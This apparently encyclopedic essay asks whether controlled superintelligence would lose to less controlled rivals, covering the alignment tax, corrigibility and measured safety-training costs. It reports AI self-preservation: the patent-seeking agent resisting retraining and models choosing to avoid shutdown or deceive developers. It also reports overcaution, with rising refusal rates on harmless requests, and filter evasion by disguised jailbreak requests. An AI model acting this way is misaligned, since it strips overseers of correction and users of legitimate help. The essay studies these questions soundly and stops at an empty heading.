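# Would controlled superintelligence lose to less controlled rivals?

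## What does it mean to say that controlled AI would lose to less controlled rivals?

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research and strategy. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying. Most plans for living safely with such a system rely on control, meaning that human operators can direct the AI, inspect what it does, correct it and stop it. An old objection to these plans is that control takes time and money and may make the AI less capable, so whoever runs a less controlled system will pull ahead, and more careful operators will have little say over the outcome.

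Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in the 1990s that controlled AI would lose to less controlled rivals. According to the online Museum of Synthetic Voices, he thought that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it clearly weaker than a machine without them, and that people competing in business, war or science would choose the stronger one. The argument is hard to assess, partly because people mean several different things by it.

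### An AI that runs a company's research

Suppose a battery manufacturer puts an AI in charge of its research department. The AI chooses which materials to test, writes the laboratory instructions, buys supplies, starts copies of itself to work on side problems and advises the board on which markets to enter. Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that a system could replace people wholesale once it combined autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. Aguirre adds that a superintelligent system might run hundreds of times faster than a person. At two hundred times human speed, it would do a year of a scientist's thinking in less than two days, including hours when the manager who has to approve the next experiment is asleep.

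Control in this company means that the managers can tell the AI to work on fast charging instead of low cost, read its records, retrain it when it has picked up the wrong goal, and switch it off. Oversight is the part of control that involves checking the AI's work, which a human or a machine can do before or after the AI's decisions are carried out. For example, a chemist might read every laboratory instruction before it goes out, or a second AI might audit the purchases at the end of the week.

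These powers are of little use if the AI works against them. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by its operators. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues explained why we should not expect it by default. Suppose the company wanted good batteries, but training left the battery AI with the goal of filing as many patents as possible. Retraining would lead it to file fewer patents, so it has a reason to prevent the managers from retraining it, even if it understands what they meant.

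Soares and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its operators' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as the off switch, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the operators' ability to correct it as it changes, which means that any copies the battery AI starts to work on side problems must be corrigible too.

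The same paper illustrates the difficulty with a simple mathematical model of an agent that has a shutdown button. The agent pursues its ordinary goals until somebody presses the button, then earns a fixed reward for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward is too small, the agent will sacrifice some of its ordinary goals to keep people from pressing the button. If the reward is too large, the agent will try to get somebody to press it, if necessary by doing something alarming. A reward equal to the best the agent could otherwise have achieved removes both incentives in the simplest version of the problem. But none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements for the button, one of which is that any sub-agents the agent builds must also obey it. These are theorems about idealised agents, not measurements of existing products.

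Later work has made the definition of corrigibility more precise. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe it as following a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. They formally define one variant, "shutdown instructability", and prove that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user.

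Controlling an AI is different from preventing people from misusing it. A filter that stops the battery AI from explaining explosives to a customer restrains the customer. The company could remove the filter and still be able to inspect, retrain and stop its AI. It could also lose all three abilities while the filter stayed in place. Both kinds of measure can have drawbacks, and people often group them together when discussing "safe" and "unsafe" models.

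### Who the rival is

The battery company could lose to quite different opponents, and the claim changes with each.

The first kind of rival is a competitor that buys the same AI and runs it with fewer limits. Nobody reads the laboratory instructions, and the AI may spend up to ten million dollars without asking, but it still obeys its owner. The two firms differ only in how much they check, so the claim is an ordinary business claim that the checks cost more than they save. If that is true, power passes from careful owners to careless ones, but people still hold it, at least as long as the careless owners' AI keeps obeying them.

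The rival could also be an AI that nobody controls, perhaps because it copied itself out of a laboratory or because its owner found out too late that it no longer accepted correction. Such an AI uses no resources on reporting to people, keeps whatever it earns, and can lie, steal or threaten where that helps. But it may start with no money, no legal standing and no data centre of its own. The claim that controlled AI would lose to this rival means that the rival's freedom of action outweighs whatever head start humans have, and that humans would lose as a species. The "strategy-stealing assumption" directly contradicts this claim. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a human group of similar size has one that works about as well.

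Another possible rival is an AI that shares its makers' aims but acts on its own judgement, without waiting for permission, and refuses corrections it considers mistaken. Its scruples can put it at a disadvantage. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, worries that at least one unaligned AI will cut ethical corners that aligned AIs will not. But a controlled AI with the same scruples has the same disadvantage, so if it lost to this rival, only the disadvantages of being controlled could explain the defeat. Whether the defeat would be bad depends on whether the rival does share its makers' aims. Soares and colleagues thought it increasingly unlikely, as goals grow more complex, that programmers would specify them perfectly at the first attempt, which is why they wanted an AI that accepts correction.

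### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises. Each makes a claim that could turn out to be false.

1. Control costs something. A controlled AI does worse work, costs more or arrives later than an otherwise similar AI without the controls. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger takes this view: Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calls safety expensive and expects that keeping a human in the loop will become very expensive indeed. The premise is false if controlled systems match or beat uncontrolled ones on everything that matters in the contest. *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes a case of this kind, on which a significant cost looks less and less likely.

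2. The cost cannot be removed. Engineers may reduce it, but some of it stays whatever they do. Vinge's remark belongs here, because it ties the weakness to the rules themselves and not to poor workmanship. One working counterexample would be enough to refute it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, described what the counterexample would look like in an early essay, Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*: a system that applies its efforts as its users would want and is also as cheap and effective as anything else that current technology allows.

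3. The cost does not shrink as AI improves. Christiano's reason for expecting growth is the price of human labour. Imagine that a piece of research costs $900 in computing and $100 in human checking, so that the check adds about 11%. Let the computing fall to $9 while the check stays at $100, and the checked research costs twelve times as much as the unchecked. Measurements over several generations of models could show the opposite, for instance if other AIs took over the checking and became cheaper at the same rate.

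4. Rivals can avoid the cost. Somebody must be able to run an AI without the controls and get away with it. A law that binds every developer, and that somebody enforces, would make this false. So would an uncontrolled AI that cost its owner more in accidents and lost property than the checks would have. Christiano drew a comparison with car safety in a 2019 forum thread, *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*: buyers care somewhat, legislators may regulate a danger that falls on others, and there are few enough developers that the leaders might all make the investment.

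5. Competition turns the cost into lost power. A firm that pays more for its research has to lose ground because of it, and the ground has to matter. This fails where the careful side starts far enough ahead, where the cost is too small to change the result, or where power depends on something other than efficiency, such as law or alliances. Kokotajlo sketches three futures in which different advantages decide who ends up in charge.

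How long control puts the careful side at a disadvantage doesn't by itself determine whether that side loses. Even if the disadvantage shrinks quickly, the careful side could lose an early contest that decides the outcome, whereas a disadvantage that can never be fully removed might be too small to decide any contest.

A user may do better with an AI that diverts some of its output than with a safe but less efficient one. Christiano models this choice in an Arbital essay. He measures an AI's efficiency by its cost relative to that of the cheapest system able to do the same job, and its safety by the share of the output that the user gets. Suppose an unsafe AI produces 100 units and diverts 40 to its own ends, while a safe but slower one produces 90 and hands over all of them. A selfish user should choose the safe one, which provides 90 units instead of 60. If the unsafe AI diverts only 5,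 the selfish user gets 95 units from it and should choose it, though the other 5 go to ends that no human chose. Christiano adds that some users may share the AI's goals, or value the growth of intelligence for its own sake, and would accept the unsafe AI even if it gave them less than the safe one.

The argument that a less productive side would lose power then rests on compound growth. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply a group's proportional influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, depending on the initial rate of return. A short calculation gives similar figures. If the careful side's resources grow at a continuous rate *g* per year and the careless side's at 10*g*, the ratio of careless to careful resources grows over ten years by a factor of *e* to the power 90*g*. That is about 30 when *g* is 3.8%, and about 1,000 when *g* is 7.7%. If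 the careless side is only 10% more productive, so that its resources grow at 1.1*g*, the same two rates of return shift the ratio by about 4% and 8% in a decade. Christiano thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems, but little chance that it could handle a tenfold one. These calculations assume a model of growth, and nobody has observed such a contest.

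### The alignment tax

Researchers call the disadvantage in these premises the alignment tax, or in many papers the safety tax. It is the extra money or time that an aligned or controlled AI requires, or the capability it lacks, compared with an otherwise similar AI. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to a talk that Christiano gave at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the corrigibility paper. In the talk, Christiano described the tax as the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is as competent as possible, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

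Alignment in this sense is about what the AI is trying to do. *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's post about the talk, treats it as one part of the larger job of making AI go well. Alignment overlaps with control but differs from it. The well-meaning autonomous AI is aligned even though nobody controls it, and an AI with hostile goals is still under control if its operators can reliably inspect and stop it. Measurements of the tax do not always separate alignment from control.

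*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* describes two extremes for the tax. If the tax is close to zero, perhaps because other researchers have already done the hard part, making a system safe takes almost no extra effort and nobody has much reason to run the unsafe version. If it is infinite, the system cannot be made safe, so the choice is between an unsafe AI and none. Most of the dispute is about cases in between, where a developer can either accept the tax or fund research that lowers it.

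In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds according to what the developer loses. The word "tax" misleadingly suggests a single sum of money.

A performance tax is the amount by which an aligned model scores below the unaligned model on some ability. Leike prefers to measure it as the extra computing the aligned model needs, each time somebody uses it, to match the unaligned model's score. If the aligned model always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100%.

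A development tax is the extra labour, computing and money needed to build the system, including researchers' time and pay for the people who rate its answers. Leike roughly guessed that the tax for InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size.

A time-to-deployment tax is the delay, in calendar time, between having a raw model and having one fit for release. The work took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike warned against assuming this improvement would continue, since more capable models will at some point need new techniques.

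How much any of these matters depends on the competition the AI faces. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. Where an AI has no competitors, a very large tax can be tolerable. Leike gives the example of AI that does alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%, which a company could afford.

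Kokotajlo addressed the same question by considering what helps a side win a contest. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks at least as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive to the extent that it is cheaper to build or run, and date-competitive to the extent that it is ready sooner, or at least not much later. In a performance competition, better performance helps a side win. In a cost competition, lower cost helps, and in a date competition, being ready sooner helps. Most real contests combine all three.

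The two lists match fairly well. A performance tax makes an AI less performance-competitive, a development tax makes it less cost-competitive, and a time-to-deployment tax makes it less date-competitive. Performance and cost overlap, though, because Kokotajlo's cost includes running a system as well as building it, and Leike's conversion turns poor performance into a higher running cost. The battery company can therefore often choose between accepting somewhat worse research from its controlled AI and buying more computing until the research is as good as its competitor's. Lost time is harder to make up for with money. If the competitor has already patented the battery, a better one three months later may be worth very little.

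### Why some conclude that control needs a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to prevent any rival from challenging it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine among the possible forms. Some people who accept all five premises conclude that control can last only under a singleton, because as long as independent powers compete, one of them can drop the controls and get ahead, and the others must then follow or lose. A singleton could forbid uncontrolled AI everywhere, and Bostrom argues more generally that it could end arms races and redirect harmful evolutionary pressures. Christiano's essay also allows for a less permanent arrangement, in which a single safety-conscious project has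 a long enough lead to use a safe but inefficient AI until somebody works out how to build one that is both safe and efficient.

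## How much do safety training and safeguards cost today's models?

The case for a singleton starts from the premise that control puts an AI at a disadvantage. Researchers can check this on today's language models by testing a model before and after safety training. Most of the published figures come from such experiments on models that anyone can download, usually far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The training nearly always teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This guards against misuse but does not make the model easier to correct or stop, so the figures are at best indirect evidence of how large the disadvantage would be for a system smarter than its overseers.

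### From test scores to computing

Researchers usually measure the tax with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If a model answers 60% of them correctly before safety training and 54% afterwards, the tax on that ability is 6 percentage points. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Φ is the score a model with those weights gets on a chosen set of tests. This difference is negative if the score rises. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead set the tax at zero in that case.

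Losing a given number of points removes a larger share of a model's ability when its original score was closer to chance. On a test where guessing gives 50%, a fall from 60% to 55% removes half of the model's margin over chance, while a fall from 95% to 90% removes a ninth. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) therefore divides the loss by the original model's margin over chance when it compares languages. Without that adjustment, the average loss across 101 languages ranged from 1.0 points for a 35-billion-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family to 9.5 points for a 31-billion-weight model in Google's Gemma 4 family. Both figures compare the original model with the finished one, so they include the effects of everything the developer did in between, not only safety training.

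Small differences in scores are also hard to distinguish from chance. On a test of 198 questions, a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a drop of one or two points could easily be chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of sixty widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart well. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

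Test points are also hard to weigh against money. Leike's conversion into extra computing helps, and by that measure a model that always needs the best of two attempts to match the original has a 100% tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives a second example, in which the model needs the best of four attempts on 10% of its tasks. Leike calculates this tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, but by Leike's own definition it is 30%. Over 100 tasks, the safer model makes one attempt at each of 90 tasks and four at each of the other ten, for a total of 130, compared with 100 for the original.

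The conversion works only if someone can tell which attempt is best. A programmer can run four versions of a program and keep the one that passes its tests. But a company choosing among four business strategies may not find out for years which was best.

### Early measurements

The first measured losses in performance were small, partly because the interventions were mild. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began with a prompt, a text placed before every question. It contained fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, 4,600 words in all. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights. On Lambada, a test of language prediction, it lowered scores slightly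 at every size, though trivial changes in how the researchers formatted the questions moved scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance substantially.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a stronger method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The first version did worse than the raw model on some standard tests of question answering and translation, according to Leike, although most customers preferred it. OpenAI then mixed some of the original training text into the new training, which reversed most but not all of the loss.

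Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, described such losses as forgetting. They applied the same kind of training to OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with three billion weights, and it lost some of the abilities it had learned from its original training text. Most techniques that reduced the forgetting also weakened the alignment. The best compromise they found was simply to average the model's weights from before and after the training, so that a weight that had gone from 0.2 to 0.6 became 0.4. They improved on this by averaging different layers in different proportions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that methods of this sort still leave a slight loss.

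### A large tax on reasoning models

Losses were far bigger in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied three of them: s1.1-32B, LIMO32B and a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All three started from the same ordinary model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, and differed in how their makers had taught them to reason.

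Huang and colleagues trained each reasoning model separately on two sets of 1,000 safety examples, going through each set five times. Both sets contain only harmful questions. The first, DirectRefusal, follows each question with a short stock thought and a flat refusal. The second, drawn from an existing collection called SafeChain, has a long piece of reasoning before each answer. To measure safety, they put 1,000 new harmful questions to each model and had an automatic judge count the harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers next to accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

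| Model | Safety examples | GPQA accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct (starting point) | none | 40.4 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | none | 58.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.4 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek 32B | none | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek 32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek 32B | SafeChain | 54.5 | 42.1 |
| LIMO32B | none | 49.5 | 29.5 |
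| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 34.9 | 1.2 |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 41.4 | 30.5 |

For s1.1-32B they also ran two mathematics tests. The model's average over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after DirectRefusal and to 56.3% after SafeChain. On AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition problems, it solved twelve before DirectRefusal and four after. DirectRefusal made the model very safe, as measured by its harmful answers, but left it worse at the three tests than the ordinary model it was trained from. Training the models to reason had made them less safe, and all three gave more harmful answers than Qwen-32B-Instruct.

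SafeChain was a milder treatment and gave less consistent results. The DeepSeek model got only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions right, too small a difference to mean much, but it still answered 42% of the harmful questions. LIMO32B's score fell by eight points, and the model became no safer.

Leike's conversion gives a rough estimate of the extra computing needed to make up for such losses. Suppose that every attempt at a question has the same independent chance of success and that somebody can recognise a right answer. The SafeChain version of s1.1-32B could then recover its old average by making a second attempt on about 29% of its tasks, a tax of 29%. The DirectRefusal version would need two attempts at every task and a third on about 61% of them, a tax of roughly 160%. Real models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions, so the true figures would be higher. Nearly all of the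 tax came from lost performance, because the training took only ten minutes on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips for DirectRefusal and fifteen for SafeChain.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable in the training sequence they studied. That sequence was simplified, and the DirectRefusal data seems especially likely to harm reasoning, because every example shows the model a canned thought followed by a refusal and none shows it a question that deserves hard thinking. DeepSeek, by contrast, described its own final stage of training as aiming at helpfulness, harmlessness and better reasoning together. The experiment shows that crude safety training can severely damage a reasoning model, but not how much of the loss a more careful developer would suffer.

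### Mismatched training data

The DeepSeek model in the experiment lost the least. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the smaller model would have written itself. Huang and colleagues guessed that familiar examples do less harm.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller related model with seven billion weights. They had the model put the reasoning and answer of each safety example into its own words, then trained it on the results. Where a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text. The model's average score on four reasoning tests was 57.8% before any safety training, 18.5% after training on the original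 DirectRefusal examples, and 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones. Rewriting the examples reduced safety only slightly. The average score on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original examples and to 96.3% with the rewritten ones.

Rewording the same examples reduced the damage to reasoning to about a quarter of what it had been. As Xie and colleagues increased the share of rewritten examples, the trained model stayed closer to the original and reasoned better. They also found that ten examples were enough to get the model to refuse effectively. That suggests the model already had most of what it needed to recognise a harmful request, and that much of the remaining training disrupted it for no benefit. Even with rewriting, the model still lost nine points of reasoning, and on another set of examples, STAR-1, rewriting improved the average by only 3.4 points.

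Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that rewording the examples solves only part of the problem. Even if a model wrote the examples itself, ordinary training makes it imitate a fixed text with equal weight on every token, although whether it refuses or complies depends mostly on how its response begins. When the researchers compared a model with a copy given safety instructions, the two differed most over the first ten tokens, especially in openings such as "Sure" and "Here", and differed little after about thirty tokens.

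Their method keeps a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and gives it a safety instruction that the student never sees. The student then writes its own answer to a question. At each token, the training compares the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to possible next tokens, and shifts the student towards the teacher. Where the two already agree, the student barely changes. The method needs a good instruction, so they tried thirty and chose the one that most often turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones.

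On Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights, the average over five tests of mathematics, science and programming rose from 84.0% to 86.6%. A combined safety score, which counts both harmful answers and wrongful refusals, rose from 83.3 to 96.4. The whole gain in the test average came from the two programming tests, while the scores in mathematics and science all fell slightly. Ordinary training on SafeChain also raised one of the programming scores by about ten points, so the apparent negative tax may have little to do with the new method. On Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the average fell from 51.7% to 48.0%. Ordinary training on SafeChain lowered it further, to 39.1%.

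### Updates that disturb unrelated abilities

Lin and colleagues' idea of forgetting can be stated more precisely. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the current error fastest. A step that makes the model better at refusing harmful questions may also make it worse at following instructions, because the two abilities depend on some of the same weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat this interference as one of several causes of the tax, along with badly chosen data and poorly calibrated refusals.

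They fix this by removing the interfering part of each step. Let *g* be the gradient of the error on some general ability, the direction in which that error rises fastest. For a small step Δθ, the error changes by approximately the inner product ⟨*g*, Δθ⟩, so a step at right angles to *g* leaves it almost unchanged. The method therefore subtracts the part of the safety error's gradient that lies along *g*. In a model with only two weights, if the safety gradient were (3, 4) and *g* pointed along (1, 0), the method would keep (0, 4). The model would learn safety a little more slowly, since the remaining gradient has length 4 instead of 5. Real models have billions of weights, so there are far more directions that avoid the conflict. Because *g* changes during training, the researchers recompute it every few steps from a couple of hundred examples of each ability they want to protect.

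Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training it first to imitate safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 64.3% to 51.9% without the correction, but only to 64.0% with it. Either way, its resistance to harmful requests on the StrongReject test rose from 45% to over 95%. Lin and colleagues' method of averaging the old and new weights brought the IFEval score back to only 60.4%, and the StrongReject score dropped to 73%.

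The correction protects only the abilities that developers choose to protect, and only over small training steps. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, started at 73.5% and ended at 70.6% with the correction and 72.1% without it. On Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the correction recovered somewhat more than half of a 24-point loss on IFEval. In one comparison, plain safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes and the corrected version took 2 hours 56 minutes, about 60% longer. Here a developer can reduce the loss in performance by training for longer, and on models this small the extra time is minor.

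Sun, Liu and colleagues combine a gentler form of the correction with reinforcement learning. They leave a safety step alone unless it would damage reasoning, and in that case remove only the damaging part. In place of examples to copy, the model gets rewards from another language model, which checks its answer to a harmful question on four points:

- whether the reasoning assesses the danger of the request
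- whether the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content
- whether the reasoning and the answer agree
- whether the model offers something useful in place of what it refused

They prove that, as long as the measure of reasoning changes smoothly, the total loss of reasoning cannot exceed a sum that depends on the squares of the step sizes. Smaller steps therefore lower this limit, but not to zero. On a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The score on one programming test fell by six points. They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, on 1,024 chips, and its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points. They call the tax effectively eliminated, which is nearly right for average scores.

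Safety training can also make models refuse more harmless requests. The seven-billion-weight version with those scores refused 47.7% of the harmless requests in three tests for overcaution, compared with 4.7% for the untrained model. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22.3% but lowered the safety test results by three points. Fu and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on one collection of harmless requests from 0.5% to 11.3%. Many of these test questions are designed to look dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Still, a chemist at the battery company who asks about flammable solvents would run into such refusals, and an average over mathematics and programming tests wouldn't show the problem.

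Together, these results count against the strong version of the second premise, that engineers cannot stop safety measures from reducing performance. Within about eighteen months of Huang and colleagues' experiment, losses of thirty points had shrunk to a few points or less on comparable models. The remaining loss is small enough to be hard to measure on a benchmark, and part of it has shifted to areas that mathematics benchmarks do not test.

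### Alignment before safety training

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing control than studies of refusals do, since refusing to explain explosives has little to do with accepting correction. It tested whether language models behave worse because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied what the training text said about such behavior. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served a typical dangerous goal such as avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or deceiving the developers. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the model's own.

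On scenarios drawn from articles, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered this rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems face such choices and behave well lowered it to 9%, though these made up only about 1% of the text. On scenarios from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Most of the effect survived later training as a chat assistant. After that training, when the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time.

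The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were included only near the end. Scores fell eleven points on each of two tests of everyday science and physical common sense, but did not fall on instruction following. Tice and colleagues did not repeat the training runs because each took about 20,000 chip-hours, so nobody knows how much two otherwise identical runs would have differed. Some of the loss may be due to chance, or to adding new text to a mixture that others had already tuned for several of those tests.

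Unlike most such tests, this one measures behaviour that matters for control, and the loss in capability is a few points. But a model can easily pick the better of two written options even if the choice doesn't reflect its goals. Models of this size cannot carry out a long deception or sabotage a project, and Tice and colleagues say that their test measures tendencies, not the ability to act on them. A superintelligent system that wanted to keep its goals would have good reason to choose the approved option.

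### The running cost of safeguards

A developer can also put filters around a model without changing it, which adds a little computation each time somebody uses the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are separate, smaller models trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content to recognise conversations about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. They block harmful exchanges even when a user has found a jailbreak, a trick that gets the main model to comply. Like trained refusals, they guard against misuse.

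Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, a serious expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about nineteen more refusals.

A year later this overhead had largely gone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first improved the filter by having it read each answer together with the question. This caught users who disguised their requests, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings, but it took 50% more computing than the previous generation of filters. They then added a first check that needs far less computing. As the main model writes, it produces internal activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. A simple formula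 called a linear probe turns these numbers into a danger score with almost no extra computing. In one worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate model. Only the exchanges that the probe flags, about 5.5%, go on to the improved filter.

The finished system needs only 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation did. If the previous generation added close to the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues had measured, the new system adds under 1% to the main model's computing. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused 0.05% of requests, some of which presumably deserved refusal. The new system also seems harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with thirteen in 695,000 for the older system, though a rate based on a single success is not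 very precise.

People who get past the filters by disguising their requests may get much worse answers than ordinary customers, because the disguise confuses the main model as well as the filter. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of GPQA questions correctly when Cunningham and colleagues asked them plainly, but only 49% and 32.3% when they used two of the attackers' disguises.

This is the best evidence that a safeguard can add almost no overhead to a large commercial model. But the safeguard depends on people knowing what to look for. Anthropic could train its filters because experts can recognise instructions for making a nerve agent. Monitoring a superintelligent AI for signs that it was working against its operators would require examples of that behaviour, and the AI could invent methods that no expert has seen.

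### Readable reasoning

For that purpose, many overseers would rather read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because it can contain signs of trouble that don't appear in the answer. On a test that grades the safety of both, the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.6 for its answers and 38.0 for its reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues' training raised these scores to 98.8 and 73.0, in the same run that lowered its MMLU score by 1.3 points.

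That 1.3-point drop came from making the reasoning safer in a model that already reasoned in words. Keeping the reasoning readable is a separate constraint, because a developer who insists on it may have to give up methods that let a model think in private abbreviations, or in activations that never become text, even if those methods turn out to be faster. In Leike's terms, the tax would be the extra computing that a readable model needs to match the capabilities of a model without that restriction. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison.

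## When does making an AI safer also make it more useful?

Benchmarks measure how many questions a model gets right, but users also care whether it does what they asked. Alignment training can make a model better at this even if it scores a few points lower on some benchmarks. These gains are the best evidence against the premise that control always makes an AI less useful, but their size depends on which model researchers use for comparison.

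### A small model that people preferred to a large one

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token of internet text, not to answer requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* illustrates the difference with a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with similar requests, such as one to explain evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because a web page that contains one such request could well be a list of them. InstructGPT instead began to explain that people went to the moon.

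Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and then ranked answers that the model had written. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its scores were used to train InstructGPT by reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

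The big model contained more knowledge than the small one, but users had trouble accessing it. A model that only predicts text gives a good answer when that is the most likely continuation, so the user has to find a prompt that makes a good answer likely. Leike explains in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that raw models are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you". He thought most OpenAI customers would choose InstructGPT over a raw model of the same size, even if the raw model used much more computing per answer.

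Standard benchmarks missed most of this gain because they tested tasks that customers seldom asked for. About 46% of the requests in OpenAI's data were for new text and 11% were for brainstorming. Classifying items and answering questions about a supplied passage, both common in benchmarks at the time, together made up only 6%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of benchmark tasks. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73% of the time, and the benchmark-trained models to that same baseline less than 30% of the time.

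InstructGPT also improved on GPT-3 in some aspects of safety. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

Contractors whose judgements had played no part in the training preferred InstructGPT about as often as those whose rankings it had learned from, which suggests that the preference did not just reflect the second group's taste. The result is relevant to control because operators can direct an AI that follows instructions. It does not show that InstructGPT was easier to inspect, correct or stop.

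### Negative taxes and windfalls

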